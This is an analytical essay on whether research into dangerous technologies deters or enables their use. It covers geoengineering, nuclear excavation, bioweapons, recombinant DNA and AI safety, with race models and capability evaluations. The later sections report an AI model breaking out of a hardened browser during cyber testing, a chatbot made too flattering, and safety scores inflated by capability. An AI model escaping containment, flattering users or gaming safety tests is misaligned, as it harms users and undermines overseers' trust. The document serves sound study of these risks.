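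Some opponents think the academics helped bring this about. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, by Bruggink, Low and colleagues, supporters of the Non-Use Agreement ask why advocates of SRM were surprised when a company appeared. The question is fair, but scientists who made the subject respectable did not necessarily create the demand for it.

Quentin Scott, of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, supports the other reading in reactions published by SRM360. He says the federal government's failure to invest in research left a vacuum that let private firms shape the field. The dates fit reasonably well. Harvard's planned flight was halted in 2021, Make Sunsets launched its balloons in 2022 and Stardust began in 2023. SCoPEx would also have studied calcium carbonate, which Stardust now wants to use in its more reflective particle. Had Harvard gone ahead, anyone could have compared Stardust's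 claims with public measurements from the stratosphere.

There is little evidence, however, that the cancelled research moved to private firms. Stardust recruited many of its staff from Israeli government research, and Keith, who helped to plan SCoPEx, has become one of the company's critics. Stardust's founders say they were worried by slow progress on emissions, and they did not mention Harvard's difficulties in their account to Meyer. Public funding has not obviously deterred private investment either, since investors gave Stardust $60 million five months after ARIA announced its programme. The formation of a constituency explains more of what has happened so far, and the cancellations probably made private firms more prominent within that constituency.

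Funding totals cannot show which reading is right, because both predict that private money will grow. Investors' internal documents would be more useful. They could show whether investors backed Stardust because no public programme was competing with it, which would mean the cancellations helped the company, or because scientific acceptance was growing, which would mean research did. Another test would be to compare kinds of SRM. ARIA is paying for outdoor work on clouds but not for any release into the stratosphere, so if blocking public research pushes work towards companies, they should concentrate on SAI and mostly avoid cloud work. This result would still need careful interpretation, because the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that people consider SAI cheaper, easier and better understood, which would attract companies anyway.

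The most revealing evidence would be how Stardust and its investors responded if independent scientists found that the company's silica picked up enough sulphuric acid in the stratosphere to lose its advantages, as Ali Akherati of Reflective expects. The constituency would look weak if the company closed or its investors left, but much more like BASF after the First World War if they raised more money for a new particle.

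## What the historical cases can and cannot prove

If Stardust's investors paid for a second particle after the first one failed, people who think research enables use would have a good example. But it would be a single company, and one that drew attention because it had alarmed people. The older cases have similar weaknesses. Writers usually chose them knowing how they ended, and nobody can rerun them without the research.

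### Choosing cases by their endings

Heninger's study of SAI belongs to AI Impacts' *Resisted technological temptations project*, which collects technologies that people had a large incentive to pursue but resisted because of ethical worries or risks to others. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because the project leaves out technologies that people went ahead with. To tell whether blocking experiments kept governments from using SAI, Heninger would also need to look for cases in which opponents blocked experiments and somebody deployed the technology anyway.

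A colleague, Korzekwa (2023), offers a rival explanation of the same case study in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. He is not surprised that nobody has deployed SRM, since it would act within months or years and global warming is not yet very costly. If he is right, governments might not have deployed SAI even if scientists had experimented freely.

People who fear research tend to cite disasters. The Manhattan Project is famous because its bombs destroyed two cities. Suppose governments researched 100 dangerous technologies and used ten of them. If historians wrote accurately about all ten but only nine of the other 90, readers would find 19 cases, and the technology would have been used in more than half of them, even though the true rate is 10%.

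### Two hundred options

Even a complete historical record would be misleading, because governments and companies mostly pay for research on technologies they already want. War, for example, helps explain both the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Japan. Research and use would therefore tend to occur together even if research had no effect on anyone's willingness to use the technology.

This kind of selection effect can make research appear to have the opposite of its real effect. In an invented example, governments have 200 options, of which 100 are promising. Without research, they would use 50% of the promising options and 5% of the others. Research deters use, cutting both rates by a fifth, to 40% and 4%. But researchers prefer promising options, so they study 80 of those and only 20 of the rest.

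| Group | Promising options used | Other options used | Share of the group used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researched | 32 of 80 | 0.8 of 20 | 32.8% |
| 100 unresearched | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 14% |

Governments would have used 41 of the researched options if nobody had studied them, so research prevented about eight uses. Anyone who compared the last column would conclude instead that research more than doubles the chance of use. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

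The researchers' preference doesn't have to be this strong. Research starts to look harmful once about 57 of the 100 options they study are promising. The error can also go the other way. If nervous funders paid mainly for research on doubtful options, with 20 promising ones and 80 doubtful ones, governments would use 11% of the researched options and 41% of the rest. Research would then seem to cut use by nearly three-quarters, when it actually cuts use by a fifth.

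The solution is to compare promising options with other promising options. That requires judging how promising each one looked before the research began, but people who know that a technology succeeded tend to think it always looked promising. Documents from the time help. The 1964 estimates show that Route 17 clearly counted as promising then, whatever the drilling found later.

### When nobody uses the technology

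The plan to dig a canal across Panama with nuclear explosives faced weak shale, a treaty against spreading fallout and a host government that opposed nuclear methods. The usual test of whether something caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have been different without it. If each obstacle was enough on its own to stop the canal, removing any one of them would have changed nothing, and the test would lead to the absurd conclusion that none of them stopped it.

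It makes more sense to ask how much each obstacle lowered the chance of a canal. Suppose, for illustration, that the government would certainly have dug the canal without any obstacles, and that each of the three had an independent 80% chance of stopping it. With all three in place, the chance of a canal is 0.8%. Without the shale it is 4%, so the engineers' discovery lowered the chance by only about three percentage points. If the shale had been the only obstacle, the same discovery would have lowered the chance from 100% to 20%. The canal is therefore poor evidence either that bad findings prevented use or that they couldn't have done so alone.

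A couple of decades without use tells us little about whether a technology will be used in the next few. In 2015, a historian could have described iron fertilisation as an idea that experiments had discredited, but scientists have since begun planning new trials. The last of the original experiments was 17 years ago. If an unused technology had a steady 2% chance each year of coming into large-scale use, there would be a 71% chance of seeing no such use in 17 years, but a better than even chance of seeing it within 35.

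Time can also make a technology less likely to be used, because the ability to use it decays. *Technically Lost*, an essay on how societies forget technologies, gives the example of Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. Its makers forgot how to produce it in the late 1980s and had to work it out again in the early 2000s. A country that has left a technology alone for thirty years may be less able to use it than its old reports suggest.

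Ideas that people drop very early are even harder to count. We know that somebody proposed using nuclear explosions to make underground chambers for Lake Tahoe's sewage because the American government later published a catalogue of Plowshare projects. Few organisations publish such records. An engineer who spends an afternoon on a calculation, sees that the idea is hopeless and throws the paper away has been deterred by research, but no historian will hear of it. The record therefore probably understates deterrence. It may also understate enabling, since someone who quietly copies a published method has good reason not to leave a record. Nobody knows how large either group is, so neither side of the debate can count these missing cases as evidence.

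### Testing a cause inside one case

Since comparisons between cases are so unreliable, historians also look closely at how one decision came about. Political scientists call this process tracing. For a claim that a research finding stopped a technology, four questions do most of the work:

1. Did the finding come before the decision?
2. Did it reach the people who decided?
3. Did they give it as a reason in private?
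4. Would other causes have been enough without it?

Timing is the easiest thing to check. The 2009 iron experiment, for example, cannot have caused Planktos's collapse the year before. But showing that research came before a decision proves very little, because many other things came before it too.

A finding or warning that arrives in time may still never reach the person making the decision. The Franck Report, for example, probably never reached President Truman. To judge whether a document was read and had any influence, historians look for distribution lists, briefing notes, marks in the margins, and a change of position soon after it arrived.

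The reasons officials give in private are the most revealing, because they choose their public ones to suit an audience. Nixon's public reasons for giving up biological weapons differed from those in the secret papers, and the canal commissioners were frankest in their private meetings. But private records are imperfect evidence, because people adjust what they say to suit their colleagues too, and minutes often omit what everyone present took for granted.

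Judging whether other causes explain a decision requires guessing what would have happened without the research, but comparing a similar decision can sometimes improve the guess. For example, Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones, even though chemical weapons had drawn more public anger. In the canal case, the United States built neither the nuclear canal nor the conventional one.

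Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protests raised the chance that scientists would cancel two SAI experiments, by 30 to 60 percentage points for Harvard's SCoPEx and by 10 to 30 for the British SPICE project. SPICE's leader blamed its cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent.

Giving a range like this is more honest than saying that protest "led to" a cancellation, and historians could do the same for research findings. The figures are rough, however. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, and the estimate for SCoPEx relies heavily on timing, since the advisory committee suspended the flight about a month after an open letter against it. The essay dates that letter to February 2022, the year after the committee acted. This is probably a slip, but it matters because the argument depends on which came first.

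### A list of 160 technologies

Another approach is to gather so many cases that the peculiarities of each matter less. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, refused or abandoned a technology. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller wanted to build. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

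Maas argues that restraint has been more common than rational self-interest would suggest or people at the time expected. He also thinks historians miss much of it because they notice the weapons governments built and assume the abandoned ones would never have worked.

The list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever they can, but it is much less useful for measuring causes. Maas calls his ratings of how strong the restraint was subjective and says that many cases need further work. Readers have also disputed his explanations. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and dreamed of touring the countryside. One critic found this deeply implausible because batteries were so weak at the time, and noted that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that the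 two explanations can't be separated, since drivers considered electric cars feminine partly because the cars made short trips and needed no hand crank. The second reader may well be right about the history, but measuring causes requires separating the explanations. If weak batteries caused the decline, nobody showed restraint and the case should come off the list.

In some cases, the supposed effect also came before its supposed cause. Verfassungsblog's essay credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. But the best-known of these, American cloud seeding over the Ho Chi Minh trail, stopped in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against using the environment as a weapon.

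A larger problem, which perfect coding would not fix, is that nobody knows how many technologies people could have given up, so the 160 cases cannot be turned into a rate. The list also doesn't compare researched technologies with unresearched ones, a comparison the dispute over research requires. AI Impacts has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names nuclear explosions in construction and biological weapons as plausible cases, but the group has investigated only three technologies, and neither is among them.

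### Counting states that wanted the bomb

Nuclear weapons cases are easier to count, because so few countries have tried to build the weapons that researchers can attempt a full list. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries are known to have at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one, and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. (A second published summary of the paper gives the number that launched a programme as 16.) So about a third of the countries that explored a programme acquired weapons, as did nearly three-fifths of those that launched one.

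Experts had expected nuclear weapons to spread to more countries than they have. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to go nuclear, according to Bunk, a website that republishes writing on American history. Only three have acquired weapons since.

These counts depend on where researchers draw the lines. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) codes a country as exploring nuclear weapons if it seriously considers building them, and as pursuing them only if it takes an important step, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology that has no other purpose. It codes Sweden as having explored but not pursued them. But Harrison writes that Sweden actively pursued nuclear weapons for years and could have built them by the late 1950s. Depending on the source, Sweden either barely started or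 stopped at the last moment, and these two histories support very different conclusions about momentum.

The nuclear data also mostly cover how countries get from interest to capacity. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, so there is almost no evidence about the step from capacity to use, which is the step that worries most opponents of SRM research.

### Civilian help and weapons programmes

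Within those limits, political scientists have tested something close to the enabling view. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements between 1950 and 2000 in which one country offered another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced threats to their security. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds. Other researchers have found similar links using different measures, including technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency and a country's own stock of scientists and uranium.

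This is the strongest statistical evidence that peaceful skills can bring a weapon closer. But the countries that received help, like the promising options in the invented example, were not a random sample. In a companion article, Fuhrmann argues that governments give nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, to build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. Allies and enemies' enemies often have dangerous neighbours, and so have their own reasons to want a bomb. Statisticians can adjust for threats they can measure, such as past wars, but it is much harder to adjust for a leader's secret intentions. A leader who already wants a bomb may sign peaceful agreements as cover.

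Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal with *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig's research had tied the spread of weapons more narrowly to sensitive assistance, such as help making the material for a bomb.

Miller later questioned whether nuclear power programmes promote weapons at all. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries started building or inherited power reactors and never pursued a weapon. Of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had begun a power programme first, and only Argentina already had a reactor running. Comparing countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, he found that those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to start seeking weapons.

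Miller accepts that power programmes provide useful skills. He thinks they also make a secret weapons project easier to detect, because they bring foreign suppliers, inspectors and obvious targets for spies. They make sanctions more painful too, since 31 countries run power reactors but only 12 make fuel rods for the most common type. Iraq did better by acquiring enrichment technology in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. American intelligence underestimated the project partly because analysts expected Iraq to use a power programme.

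Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. A country can sign agreements to train physicists without building a power station, and so gain the skills without depending on foreign fuel. Miller's result is also weaker than it sounds, because so few countries have started weapons programmes that a moderate effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

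For decades, governments have imposed inspections and export rules because they feared that reactors would lead to bombs. Miller suggests that these controls may partly explain why the link between the two is weak in the data. If so, the nuclear record supports the view that institutions decide the effect of research, and it gives no reason to expect an equally weak link for a technology without inspectors.

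### What each case can support

A single case can show that something is possible or refute a claim that it always happens, but it cannot show how often it happens. The three main cases therefore differ in how much they prove, depending on the claim.

| Case | Claim | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear excavation | Bad findings can change the minds of people who favoured a project | Strong | The commissioners admitted it in private |
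| Nuclear excavation | Bad findings prevented the canal | Weak | Other obstacles may each have been enough |
| Nuclear excavation | Independent review made the Americans stop sooner | Weak to moderate | The two countries differed in too many other ways |
| Biological weapons | A government can give up a weapon after trials show that it works | Strong | The United States did so in 1969 |
| Biological weapons | Bad research findings led it to do so | Weak | The secret papers stressed low military value |
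| Biological weapons | Research made Japan's attacks possible | Strong | Ishii's unit developed the weapons and helped to deliver them |
| Iron fertilisation | Poor results cooled expert opinion | Moderate | Experts named effectiveness and side effects as their reasons |
| Iron fertilisation | Poor results have deterred use for good | None yet | Scientists are planning new trials |

The first and fourth rows disprove the claim that research inevitably leads to use, and the sixth disproves the opposite claim, that research on dangerous technologies is harmless because governments will act sensibly. Hardly anyone defends either extreme. Testing the moderate claims, that research usually deters use or usually enables it, requires knowing how often each outcome occurs, and three cases that writers picked for being interesting cannot show that.

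Of the three cases, nuclear excavation is the best for studying how a finding affects a decision, mainly because the commission's private transcripts survive. The biological weapons case also has good documents, but they mostly concern whether the United States needed the weapons. Iron fertilisation is the least useful because historians have a survey of experts but know very little about what funders told one another. More evidence could emerge, since the decisive years were roughly 2007 to 2012, many of the people who turned down further experiments are probably still working, and their committees presumably kept minutes.

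## Whether making a risky technology safer increases its use

Most of the research described so far looked for dangers, and finding one gives people a reason to stop. Drilling in eastern Panama found shale too weak for steep slopes, and the scientists who tested iron fertilisation checked for side effects. Other researchers try to remove a danger, for example by designing a nuclear explosive that releases less radioactivity. If they succeed, people have one less reason to stop.

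Removing a danger can increase a technology's use in three ways. It can remove an objection, so that a regulator, a neighbouring country or a worried public no longer blocks the technology. It can lower the expected harm from accidents, which makes some uses worthwhile that were previously too risky. The technique that removes the danger may also improve performance, so that even people who care nothing about safety want more of the technology. For example, better brakes make a racing car safer, and they also make it faster round a lap because the driver can brake later.

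### When extra use cancels the gain

Suppose a government uses a technology twice, with a 10% risk of an accident each time, so it should expect 0.20 accidents. Researchers then cut the risk to 4% per use. With two uses, the government would now expect only 0.08 accidents. But the lower risk makes the technology more attractive, so the government uses it six times and expects 0.24 accidents, more than before the research. At five uses, it would expect 0.20, the same as before.

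| Uses after the improvement | Expected accidents | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | None |
| 3 | 0.12 | One-third |
| 5 | 0.20 | All |
| 6 | 0.24 | More than all |

In general, if the risk per use falls from *r*₀ to *r*₁ while the number of uses rises from *n*₀ to *n*₁, expected accidents fall only when

*n*₁ / *n*₀ < *r*₀ / *r*₁

Total harm falls only if use grows by a factor of less than 2.5, the factor by which the risk shrinks here. EconLog's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* compares this to prices, though it admits the analogy is imperfect. People buy more of something when it gets cheaper, but they spend more on it in total only if their demand is elastic.

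Counting accidents alone leaves out the benefits. Six uses provide three times the benefit of two, and the government might reasonably accept a fifth more accidents in return. People who are exposed to the accidents but get none of the benefits would probably disagree.

### Drivers in safer cars

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. It differs from moral hazard in insurance, where people take more risks because somebody else will pay for the damage.

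The best-known evidence comes from American roads. From the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety features. The economist Sam Peltzman reasoned that drivers balance the danger of a crash against things they want, such as a shorter journey, so protecting them should lead them to drive less carefully. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking after the rules began. He concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, had fully offset the reduction in deaths inside them.

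*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among drivers and passengers. Peltzman had worked from overall trends in deaths, which also depend on the economy and many other factors. Most later studies that used similar data found a smaller effect than his. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) detected some extra risk-taking, but the engineering improvements appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) used a richer data set and found little or no sign of extra risk-taking. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper) produced new but imprecise estimates.

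Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most studies had found some offsetting behaviour but had relied on national or state totals, which cannot show how individual drivers respond. They studied individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which is closer to Peltzman's result. Estimates of how much of the safety benefit is lost therefore range from almost none to all of it, and most researchers who found a loss put it in between.

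Riskier behavior may offset more of the benefit of safety improvements when people are competing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that racing drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, the safety changes had no effect on average on the number of driver casualties. Racing drivers have more to gain from speeding than ordinary motorists do, since it may win them the race rather than save them a few minutes.

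### Safety in a race

The political scientist Robert Trager and four colleagues have modelled how competition might cancel out a safety gain. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company about it. Yet several years later, deployed systems are just as risky as before.

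In the model, each company chooses how capable a system to build. At a given level of knowledge, a more capable system is riskier, but it earns more if there is no disaster and is more likely to beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given capability less risky. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies may respond by building more capable and riskier systems, and that competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

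In an invented example, two companies can each release either a cautious system, with a 1% risk of disaster, or a bold one, with a 10% risk. Winning the market is worth 10 units to a company, and each company would lose 40 units in a disaster. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a bold system beats a cautious one 80% of the time. Whatever its rival does, a company that switches from cautious to bold raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, worth 3 units. The switch also raises the risk of disaster by 9 percentage points, an expected loss of 3.6 units, so both companies stay cautious.

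Now suppose researchers cut the risk of the bold system to 6%. The extra risk lowers each company's expected payoff by only 2 units, so both companies switch. The chance of at least one disaster rises from about 2% to nearly 12%, and each company still wins half the time.

The rise is this sharp because the companies had only two systems to choose from. In the full model, they can increase capability gradually, and competition usually reduces the safety gain without reversing it. Total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of capability and the model uses a particular formula for deciding who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

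The argument fails when companies are already at the model's "performance boundary", where making a system any more capable would be prohibitively expensive. They cannot respond to a safety improvement by building something more powerful, so the improvement always reduces risk. In the invented example, if the bold system's risk had started at 8%, both companies would already have chosen it, and cutting the risk to 4% would have nearly halved the chance of disaster. So safety research is most useful when companies care little about safety. If they are fairly cautious, only very large improvements are sure to help. The model does not account for the possibility that safety research moves the boundary by making more powerful systems affordable.

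*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, applies similar reasoning to rival states. If those states are holding back their riskiest technologies, making the technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even cause harm.

More recent work suggests that faster development could cancel only part of the benefit of safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their computing power between making AI more capable and other work. In the starting scenario, they spend half their computing power on capability and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to the same pace, that chance would fall to 63%. But they respond by raising capability's share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan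 tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies volunteered for safety controls and audits. The audits could lower risk, but each company would still gain as much as before from going faster. The inputs, including the 75%, describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the direction of the result is more informative than the exact figures.

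In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. This supports the assumption that competition changes how much risk people accept, but it is weaker evidence about how they would respond to a safety breakthrough.

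### Cleaner nuclear explosives

Designers worked on low-fallout explosives to remove an objection to Project Plowshare, which needed to make usable craters without producing more fallout than neighbours would tolerate. Fission, which splits heavy atoms, produces most of the dangerous debris in fallout. Fusion, which joins light atoms, produces much less, so designers tried to get more of the energy from fusion.

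The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used its 1962 Sedan test to reassure people. Staff first entered the crater in February 1963, seven months after the explosion. According to the AEC's *Plowshare Program*, radioactivity was low enough for them to work on the crater floor, and the exploration "conclusively proved" that thermonuclear explosives could move earth safely on a large scale. The exploration proved much less than that, because it did not measure the fallout that had come down elsewhere the previous July.

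The 1963 test ban treaty made cleaner explosives essential because it prohibited radioactive debris from crossing a border. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Ernest Graves*, Graves recalls that the treaty did not end nuclear excavation because supporters of excavation argued that they could make the explosives clean enough to comply. He also had no doubt that scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had conceived Plowshare to keep nuclear testing going. If he was right, the scientists had a reason to promise clean explosives whether or not anyone needed a canal.

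The explosives never became clean enough, so nobody can say whether achieving that would have led to their use. Even with a perfectly clean explosive, the weak shale in Panama would still have been a problem for the canal planners. But the promise of a safer explosive helped supporters keep the programme going, and the AEC kept making test craters until the end of 1968. Safety research can therefore prolong work on a technology without making it safe enough to use.

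### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is a better test, because concern about safety faded and use then grew enormously. Scientists make it by joining genetic material from different organisms, often to put new genes into bacteria. In July 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments because they feared that harmless microbes might become resistant to antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. Berg and Singer recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists everywhere observed the pause.

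The following February, scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. They had little data but decided, over the loud objections of some well-known participants, that the research should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health published such rules in 1976. The rules prohibited some experiments and required both physical containment (secure laboratories) and biological containment (microbes too weak to survive outside them) for others.

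Researchers then tested the fears directly. In 1979, for example, American scientists reported that mice hardly ever became infected when exposed to bacteria engineered to carry the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice. Regulators relaxed the rules as such evidence accumulated. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching them.

The safety studies helped to increase use, and the later record suggests that the increase was justified. Berg and Singer count millions of experiments in the first twenty years, with no documented hazard to public health. Berg later extended the claim to thirty years and hundreds of millions of experiments. When the risk of each experiment is close to zero, even a very large increase in their number adds little harm.

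Both authors had helped to lead the original debate, so they are not neutral, but it would have been hard for anyone to hide a serious epidemic. More importantly, the studies mostly found that the danger had been small all along, rather than making it smaller. This makes them better evidence for the value of testing fears than for risk compensation. The process also relied heavily on the scientists' own judgement. Katja Grace, who has written a case study of Asilomar, describes the group that designed the guidelines as mostly scientists.

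The good safety record of recombinant DNA research comes mainly from ordinary experiments. The 2011 bird flu experiments also used recombinant DNA techniques, and if a virus made that way ever caused a pandemic, the record would be much worse.

### Training on human feedback

The best-known AI safety technique that also increased AI's use is training on human feedback. It began as an alignment method, a way to make an AI system do what people intend, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. For a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly.

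Early language models continued the text they were given, so a question might produce a list of more questions. In January 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained on human feedback to answers from a model over 100 times larger without that training. That November, it released ChatGPT, which attracted tens of millions of users within months.

The training made offensive answers less common, which weakened an objection to releasing chatbots and reduced the damage from embarrassing mistakes. It also made chatbots much more useful. Nobody knows how much of their growth was due to the training, because developers could have taught models to follow instructions in other ways, such as by having them imitate good answers written by people. Without the training, chatbots would probably have arrived somewhat later and worked less well.

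A chatbot can please users without protecting them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on users' short-term reactions.

### Safety scores and general capability

If safety and usefulness improve together, it is hard to tell how much of the progress is in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of language models' scores on safety tests with the models' general capability and the computing power used to train them. More capable models scored better on many of the safety tests. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more powerful model, and might then feel justified in releasing it more widely.

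This doesn't show that safety research made the models more capable, because the correlation would also appear if greater capability improved the safety scores. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test is good. The results come from models that existed by 2024, and developers can train models to do well on particular tests, so the correlations may have changed since then.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers whether safety research itself speeds up progress in AI capabilities. Gan asks what happens if a regulator must decide how a company divides its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, deciding early leads to little loss unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. The regulator may then misjudge how large the loss from the rule will be.

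### Methods that developers will adopt

Supporters of safety research reply that a method improves safety only if developers use it. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats developers as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. They can adopt several methods if each reduces usefulness only slightly, and a method that improves the product doesn't count against the limit. Redwood Research adds that lost usefulness may explain less than half of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, so even a measure that barely reduces usefulness can prove infeasible.

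Whether a safety method also improves the product matters most with careless companies. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that careful companies may give up profitable contracts for safety, while careless ones may reject even convincing safety research if it costs them money. If so, an expensive safety method could slow the careful companies and leave the careless ones ahead. But a careless company would still adopt training on human feedback, because customers like the result. In Trager's model, such a company is also the least likely to cancel out the safety gain by building a more capable system, since it may already be building the most capable one it can.

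This is a good reply for AI products that companies would release anyway, but a much weaker one for a technology that people have avoided using because of its dangers, such as stratospheric aerosol injection. A government might use it for the first time if a less harmful particle were available. Expected accidents would then rise from zero, however small the remaining risk. The case for developing such a particle must therefore depend on the benefits of using it, or on the chance that some government would otherwise have used a more harmful one.

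## Whether measuring dangerous AI capabilities leads to restraint

A government can test stratospheric aerosol injection without going on to use it, but an AI company is usually testing a model that it has already spent heavily on and plans to sell. If the tests find a dangerous capability, the company can stop training, cancel or delay the release, limit access, or add safeguards and continue. Most such findings so far have led to limits on access or added safeguards.

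### From a feared harm to a verdict

Evaluators begin with a harm and work out what someone would need to cause it. To make a dangerous virus, for example, an untrained person would have to plan the work, get the materials, carry out the laboratory procedures and correct mistakes. The evaluators then choose tasks that stand in for those steps. They may give an AI model exam questions, ask it to find the error in an experiment or, for computer attacks, have it break into real software.

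Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. METR lists full elicitation among the elements that developers' policies share. A model can fail a task because the instructions were poor, it lacked a tool or its makers had trained it to refuse. Evaluators therefore switch off some safeguards, supply software tools and allow many attempts, as attackers can also try many times. If a model can break into a system 5% of the time, an evaluator who allows one attempt will probably conclude that it can't, but one who allows 50 has about a 92% chance of seeing it succeed.

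Finally, the company compares the results with a threshold, which is usually a written description rather than a score. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. No test measures that directly, so someone has to judge whether the model meets the description. Low scores on easy tasks can be fairly convincing evidence that it doesn't, but high scores often mean only that the company can no longer rule it out.

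OpenAI went through these steps with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently revealed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had known about. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it broke out of it and ran commands on the computer.

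OpenAI decided that this met the threshold, but no published formula determines when such results count as "many" systems or "all" severities. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that when the security firm Irregular tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved and no model could attack a fully protected target. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, although it could have argued for a lower rating.

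### What developers promised

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are needed.

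Both ratings delay a model only until the company thinks its safeguards are good enough, so a company that builds safeguards quickly need not wait long. The stopping condition is set in advance, but the people who apply it work for a company that gains from releasing the model.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first company to publish a framework tying safeguards to its models' capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Other companies followed with their own frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such frameworks for their AI laws.

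Anthropic (2026) dropped its pledge to pause development in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. The company would now continue if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review.

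The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He may be right that a rigid rule written in 2023 would have suited the models of 2026 poorly. But the executive's reason for the change was competition, and a promise to pause was supposed to hold despite competition.

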